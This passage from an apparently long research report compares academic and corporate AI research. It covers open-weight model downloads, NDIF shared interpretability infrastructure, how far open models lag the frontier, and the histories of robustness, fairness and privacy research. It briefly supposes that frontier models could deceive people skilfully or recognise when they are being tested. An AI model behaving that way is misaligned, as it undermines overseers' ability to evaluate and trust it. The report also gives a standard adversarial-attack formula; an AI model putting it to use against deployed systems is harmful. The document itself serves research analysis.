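Downloads show the same shift. By March 2026, Chinese open models had 1.15 billion downloads and American ones had 723 million, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). China had taken the lead only the previous summer. In February 2026, 69% of new modified models were built on Qwen. About three quarters of downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the size that most of these interpretability studies use. Automated systems inflate the figures by downloading small models repeatedly, but measures that don't depend on downloads also put Chinese models ahead.

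### Sharing one large model

The largest open-weight models are too big for most university groups to run. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is more than ten 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, lets many researchers experiment on one shared copy of such a model.

Its software, NNsight, separates the experiment from the machine that runs it:

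1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code specifying which activations to read or change.
2. NNsight converts the code into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF inserts those operations into the computation of a model that is already loaded.
4. The researcher receives only the values they asked to save.

In a small example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues prompt an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to a high value, which makes the model continue with a word such as "lie". The instructions take three lines of code. Running the experiment on a much larger model mainly requires naming a different model, because NDIF handles the hardware.

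The project received $9 million from the US National Science Foundation and runs partly on DeltaAI, a public computing cluster in Illinois, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Remote access is now free for researchers, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. This removes much of the hardware problem, but the service hosts only models with public weights.

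With the same approach, a company could run its closed model behind software like NNsight and let outside researchers read and change activations without giving them the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed their system as a possible standard for this kind of access. The company would still have to trust that nobody could use this access to copy the model or learn how to defeat its safeguards.

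### What academics owe to companies

Companies supplied many of the methods as well as the models. Barez and colleagues trace modern mechanistic interpretability partly to the journal Distill, where Chris Olah and others described features and circuits in image models. Anthropic published one of the two 2023 studies that introduced sparse autoencoders for language models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later developed widely used versions.

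But researchers outside the large companies published the other 2023 study, and both studies draw on decades of academic work on sparse coding, including research on vision in the 1990s. The companies' most distinctive contribution was scale. They also trained some of the best-known autoencoders on their own closed models, which outsiders couldn't use.

Academics have done much of the checking since then. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a University of Luxembourg review of 138 studies, lists several results that ought to worry users of the method. In some tests, autoencoders trained on a model with random weights earned interpretability scores similar to those for a trained model, so researchers can't always use the scores to distinguish what a model has learned from structure that was there already. In a test of how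 well different methods control which language a model answers in, one based on sparse autoencoders scored 42.3, while a much simpler one scored 84.5. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods worked on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

The tools companies release affect which questions academics can ask. For *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the researchers wanted to test transcoders, which imitate what one component of a model does instead of rebuilding its activations. But they knew of no public transcoders for two of their models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The second Gemma Scope release provides both autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models. Making them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release.

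Researchers outside companies now make some of these tools themselves. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses transcoders that other researchers made for Llama and Qwen models, and also releases new ones. But nobody outside a company has matched Gemma Scope 2, and the team that made it has turned mainly to other work.

### Do the findings hold for the strongest models?

The best open-weight models are not far behind. Epoch AI puts their average lag behind the best closed models at four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the ECI, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. The gap depends on what is being measured:

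| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Overall capability (ECI) | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, UK AI Security Institute | 4–7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the third from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The last two come from *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares 17 benchmarks. Private benchmarks may be the better guide, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

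The models that academics study lag much further behind. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of more than 18,000 papers that evaluate language models, found that the main model in papers published in April 2026 scored about 22 ECI points below the best model available at the time, up from about 8 points three years earlier. Most of these papers are in medicine or span several disciplines, so the figure for interpretability could be quite different. But closed weights can't be the main cause of such a large lag, since the best open-weight model is only about 8 points behind the best model overall. Slow publication and the use of older or cheaper models must account for most of it.

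A finding about a small model may not apply even to another small one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests a change in training that lets the strongest direction in the activations bypass the autoencoder. The paper measures the effect by having one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict when the feature will be active. For the most important features, the change improved these predictions on GPT-2, three Pythia models and a Qwen model, but made them worse on Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Gemma 2 family, scores fell for the 2-billion-parameter model and rose slightly for the 9-billion one.

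Small models may also lack the behaviour that researchers want to explain. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) looks for a mechanism in models that handle both images and text, starting with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and repeating the search at three other sizes. In one task, the model had to get the second letter of a list right in both versions of a paired test:

| Parameters | Pairs with both answers right |
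|---|---|
| 2 billion | 48.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.5% |
| 8 billion | 97.4% |
| 32 billion | 100.0% |

The smallest model failed more than half the time, so there were fewer cases in which to look for the mechanism. The researchers also had to search each model from scratch for the components involved. Finding the same kind of mechanism at every size is good evidence that it is general, but doesn't show where to find it in a larger model.

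The problem is more serious for alignment. If only the strongest models can deceive people skilfully or recognise that they are being tested, researchers won't find the mechanism in smaller ones. Barez and colleagues list scaling to larger models among the field's open problems. Outsiders can test their findings on the largest open-weight models through NDIF, but only the companies can test them on their strongest closed models.

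### If companies stopped releasing weights

Academic interpretability research would survive, because companies can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. Universities have the methods, the students and many unanswered questions about existing models. Models from nonprofits, including Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from EleutherAI, could also support basic research for years.

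However, academic interpretability research would quickly become less relevant to the strongest models if every company stopped releasing weights today. The best open models, now four months behind, would be 16 months behind within a year, and nonprofits and universities couldn't close that gap on their current budgets.

Meta and Alibaba, two of the most important suppliers of open models, already keep some of their best models closed. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an interface. Other companies still release strong open models, including Moonshot with Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai with GLM-5.3. A complete halt to open releases seems unlikely, since several competitors in more than one country would all have to stop. Losing only the small Qwen models would still be disruptive, but researchers could switch to another family, as many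 did from Llama to Qwen.

Universities are therefore likely to keep publishing a large share of interpretability papers, but companies will decide how close to the frontier the models in those papers can be. Public funding for computing can't change that unless it also pays for training large open models or leads companies to let outsiders examine closed ones.

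## What do robustness, fairness and privacy research show?

Research on the harms of AI can stay mostly academic even while companies take over building the models. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies took part in 20–23% of the papers at three leading conferences on responsible AI (the ethical, social and legal side of the subject) from 2018 to 2022, with no upward trend. Their share at ten leading general AI conferences rose from 29% to 37% over the same years.

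Fairness makes up much of responsible AI. It is one of three older fields that, like alignment, study what can go wrong with AI:

- Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to resist inputs that someone has designed to fool it.
- Fairness research studies how models treat some groups of people worse than others.
- Privacy research studies how models leak personal data. Its main formal tool is differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data.

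The evidence only partly supports each of three common explanations for the companies' role: that robustness research stayed in universities because experiments were cheap, that companies took up privacy research because their products needed it, and that they set up fairness teams because of public criticism.

### Georgetown's broad count

Georgetown University's Research Almanac puts much of this work in a very broad category, "AI safety". ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists clusters on data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), algorithmic fairness, gender bias and the detection of inputs unlike the training data.

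From 2019 to 2024, eight of the ten largest producers of articles in this category were universities or academies. Google came seventh and Microsoft tenth, but their articles had more citations on average than those of any university in the top ten. The table shows five of the ten. Its last two columns are derived from ETO's separate figures for highly cited articles.

| Organisation | Articles | Mean citations | Share highly cited | Mean citations of the rest |
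|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 | 20% | 24 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 56.5 | 25% | 22 |
| Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 21% | 28 |
| Google | 363 | 199.5 | 33% | 33 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 26% | 26 |

Google's lead comes almost entirely from 119 articles that average 540 citations each. Its other articles do only slightly better than Berkeley's.

The ten most active companies contributed to at most 1,787 articles, or about 3% of the roughly 56,000 in the category. Smaller companies would add to that, but industry's share is clearly far lower here than at the leading conferences.

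The almanac is unreliable for tracking trends. ETO's earlier figures imply about 13,500 articles with American authors for 2018–2023, but the later edition has only 11,829 for 2019–2024. American output was growing, so the total should have risen, and ETO's underlying data or classification must have changed.

### Robustness: cheap attacks, expensive defences

The simplest attack on an image classifier needs very little computing:

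x′ = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>L)

Here x is the image and L measures the model's error. The attacker works out how a change in each pixel would affect the error, then shifts every pixel in the direction that increases the error. The constant ε keeps the shifts too small for people to notice. An ordinary desktop GPU can do this for one image in a fraction of a second.

Adversarial training is a defence in which developers attack a model throughout its training so that it learns to resist. If each attack takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual. Academics can afford that for a small image model, but not for a large language model.

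Frontier companies seem to write few robustness papers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contributed to at most about 5% of the robustness papers in the LessWrong conference survey, assuming robustness makes up the same share of their conference papers as of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues collected. This estimate excludes other companies and unpublished results.

Some evidence suggests that companies began studying robustness before academia did. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) searched conference papers for the term "adversarial" and found that academia lagged industry by about two years. However, the term also covers generative adversarial networks, a once-popular method of producing images, so the lag may have little to do with robustness.

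Companies may publish few robustness papers because they gain little by revealing ways to break their own products. The low cost of this research explains why universities could do it, but not why companies would do less of it, since they can afford cheap experiments too. A yearly count of robustness papers by sector would help to test the first explanation, but none seems to exist.

### Privacy: a problem that companies have to solve

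Differential privacy gives an exact meaning to the promise that one person's data will make little difference. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular person. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 0.1, adding someone's data can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. Developers achieve this by adding random noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate.

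Companies that hold customers' data have an obvious use for such a guarantee, and they do study privacy. Ahmed and colleagues sorted the abstracts of 10,799 responsible AI papers into ten themes. Company papers concentrated on bias, explainable AI and algorithmic fairness, while academic papers gave more space to moral concerns and equity. The two sectors converged on privacy and data governance. Strauss and colleagues noticed that privacy and security stood out among Google DeepMind's papers. They attributed this to the company's need to offer its products securely through the cloud, but didn't test that explanation.

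Product needs may also affect which version of a problem researchers study. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes a workshop that Google researchers organised on federated learning, a way of training a model on people's devices without collecting their data in one place. The workshop dealt more with keeping data from attackers than with privacy as a human right. Keeping data from attackers is an engineering problem for a company that has the data, but treating privacy as a right might lead people to ask whether the company should have it at all.

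Academics are interested in privacy even though they have no product to protect. Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) summarises a review of 328 Chinese papers on AI ethics, in which privacy was the most common concern. The same report counts 27 privacy papers in the main programme of NeurIPS in 2022, up from 12 in 2020, but doesn't divide them by sector. Companies probably took up privacy research because of product needs, but there is no sign that this pushed academics out of the field.

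### Fairness: a level share and a few influential companies

The 20–23% figure covers 851 papers from FAccT (the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency) and two similar conferences. Ahmed and colleagues checked the affiliations by hand and counted a paper if at least one author had a company affiliation. In a wider sample of 36,022 journal and conference papers, companies took part in roughly 15% or less each year, again with no rise.

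A narrower review gives a similar figure. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that 82 of 95 studies had only academic authors. The other 13 (14%) had both academic and company authors.

Industry's rising share at general conferences is less certain than its steady share in responsible AI. Coakley and colleagues studied a different set of leading conferences and found that industry's share had peaked by 2021. But the gap between the two kinds of conference was already about nine percentage points in 2018, so it doesn't depend on the later trend.

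Author counts at FAccT alone show a different pattern. The table combines data from the 2022 and 2023 editions of the Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report*.

| Year | All authors | Industry authors | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 71 | 5 | 7% |
| 2020 | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| 2021 | 302 | 53 | 18% |
| 2022 | 772 | 181 | 23% |

The original charts label these numbers as papers, but they must be authors. They total 783 for 2018–2021, including 166 for 2019, whereas *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) found only 224 papers for those four years.

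Industry's share of FAccT authors tripled while its share of papers across the three conferences stayed level. Larger company teams could explain part of the difference. However, Ahmed and colleagues also found no rise when they split each paper's credit among its authors, so the two sources are still hard to reconcile. Even the highest figure, 23% of authors in 2022, is below the 30% that Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues found at a language-processing conference that year.

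Company papers are unusually influential in this field too. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three responsible AI conferences have an industry author, and six have only industry authors. Google appears on ten of the 50 and Microsoft on nine. But among 519 firms that had published AI research, 65.5% had no responsible AI papers.

### Did criticism create the fairness teams?

Abdalla and Abdalla date technology companies' spending on AI ethics to the second half of the 2010s, when public opinion was turning against them, partly because foreign agents had used Facebook to influence the 2016 US election. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and Amazon later co-funded a $20 million programme on fairness with the US National Science Foundation. Abdalla and Abdalla compare these companies with the tobacco industry, which funded academic research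 to look responsible and cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. They concede that they can't prove the technology companies had similar intentions, because no court case has made them release the relevant documents.

Recruitment is a rival explanation. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 firms. They argue that AI scientists care about such principles, so companies competing to hire them have to adopt some. But publishing principles costs far less than employing researchers, so recruitment may explain why companies publish principles better than it explains why they fund research teams. Both explanations can also be true, since criticism that damages a company's reputation may make it harder to hire.

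Ahmed and colleagues examined 32 million patent citations and found that companies' patents seldom cite responsible AI papers. If companies mainly wanted better products from this research, their patents should draw on it. The low citation rate supports the view that reputation matters more to them, though a company can make a product fairer without patenting anything.

### What happened to the teams

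Teams that exist to protect a company's reputation are vulnerable when they criticise the company. In 2020 Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, though Google called her departure a resignation. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) describes the episode as an attempt to censor research critical of Google's business.

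Broader cuts followed. Twitter dismissed almost all of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of the members to work on generative AI. General cost-cutting was part of the reason. In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) noted that many of the conference's past sponsors had made significant layoffs and were spending less on attending conferences.

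Publication counts don't yet show how much research the cuts ended. Ahmed and colleagues' main data stop in 2022. They found a similar level of industry participation at FAccT in 2023, but researchers had probably done much of that work before the cuts. Strauss and colleagues say that by March 2025 only academics were still paying attention to ethics and bias in generative AI, but this is probably too strong, because their charts omit categories with fewer than ten papers. They also note that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be dealt with before release. Some of the work may therefore have moved into alignment teams instead of ending.

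### Company money in academic fairness research

For the Grey Hoodie Project, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They recorded which of them had ever received a grant or award from a large technology company, and which had any financial tie to one, including a past job or a student fellowship. Their percentages leave out professors whose history they couldn't find.

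| Professors | Grant or award | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one AI ethics paper since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The share of AI ethics professors with company grants, 58%, is the same as for AI professors in general, though people often cite it as evidence that companies have captured AI ethics. Companies may simply be funding AI researchers, some of whom also write about ethics. The difference in financial ties, 97% against 88%, comes from so few people that it could be chance. The funding of another 16 ethics professors is unknown, so the true share with grants could be from 39% to 71%.

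A professor who hopes for another grant may still avoid some questions, even if colleagues in other fields have the same incentive. However, most of the grants may not have been for ethics research, and the study didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote.

FAccT relies heavily on company money. In 2022 it raised $365,000 from sponsors, 71% of it from companies and the rest from foundations. Company money covered about a third of its expenses. Without sponsors, registration fees would have fallen almost $200,000 short of covering essentials such as the venue and streaming. The steering committee rejected Google and Meta as sponsors that year, but FAccT accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google.

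Sponsors have no say over which papers the conference accepts, but members still worry about sponsors' influence. Respondents to Laufer and colleagues' survey complained about the conference's close links with industry. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so the survey can't show how common the worry is.

Young and colleagues give the example of Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its system and gave them access to the source code. It also set the limits of the audit, and four of the audit paper's eight authors were its employees. The audit tested whether the system met the "four-fifths" standard in US employment guidelines. If the highest pass rate for any group is 50%, for instance, every other group's must be at least 40%.

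The software met the standard. FAccT published the paper in 2021, and Pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited". The authors had disclosed the arrangement, and nothing suggests the result was wrong, but Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed.

### Which field does alignment resemble?

Three factors might explain companies' role, and alignment resembles a different field on each of them. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

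| Field | Cost of experiments | Commercial value | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Low for attacks, high for defences | Growing, as products face more attacks | An interface or a model's weights |
| Fairness | Mostly low | Mainly avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity | Deployed systems and data on the people they affect |
| Privacy | Low for theory, higher for large models | High for companies with personal data | Company data or a public substitute |
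| Alignment | From a few dollars to several frontier training runs | High for human feedback, low for model organisms | From an interface to partly trained models |

Of the three fields, robustness is the most like alignment in its research costs. In both, outsiders can do many experiments cheaply, and academics have entered in large numbers. But some alignment problems, such as skilful deception, appear only in the strongest models, whereas even a small image classifier has real weaknesses that robustness researchers can attack.

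Companies have a commercial reason to do some kinds of alignment research but not others. They need training with human feedback for their products, just as they need privacy research. Research on model organisms is more like fairness research, since the results can embarrass a company. What happened to the fairness teams suggests that such work is at greater risk when a company's priorities change. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year, so a company's public commitment to alignment doesn't guarantee that the work will continue.

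Companies treat safety and responsible AI differently. Among the eleven institutions that Strauss and colleagues studied, companies had a larger share of safety papers than of other generative AI papers. In responsible AI, their share is smaller than in AI generally. This may be partly because some frontier companies, above all Anthropic, made safety part of their purpose from the start, whereas the large technology companies added fairness teams to existing businesses.

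Alignment research looks most like fairness auditing in its need for access. METR takes no money from AI companies, but its tests inside Anthropic and OpenAI required the companies' consent, as the Pymetrics audit did. Fairness researchers, however, can often test a product without its maker's help, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with facial recognition, and people rejected by a hiring system can complain or sue. Nobody outside a company can do the same for a model that the company uses only internally.

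Alignment researchers also have more employers to choose from than fairness researchers had. Only about 11% of FAccT authors in 2022 worked for governments, nonprofits or other organisations outside universities and companies, whereas nonprofits are the largest group of employers on McAleese's list. When a company cuts its alignment team, the members can look for work at places such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, so they have a better chance of continuing their research outside industry than most fairness researchers had.
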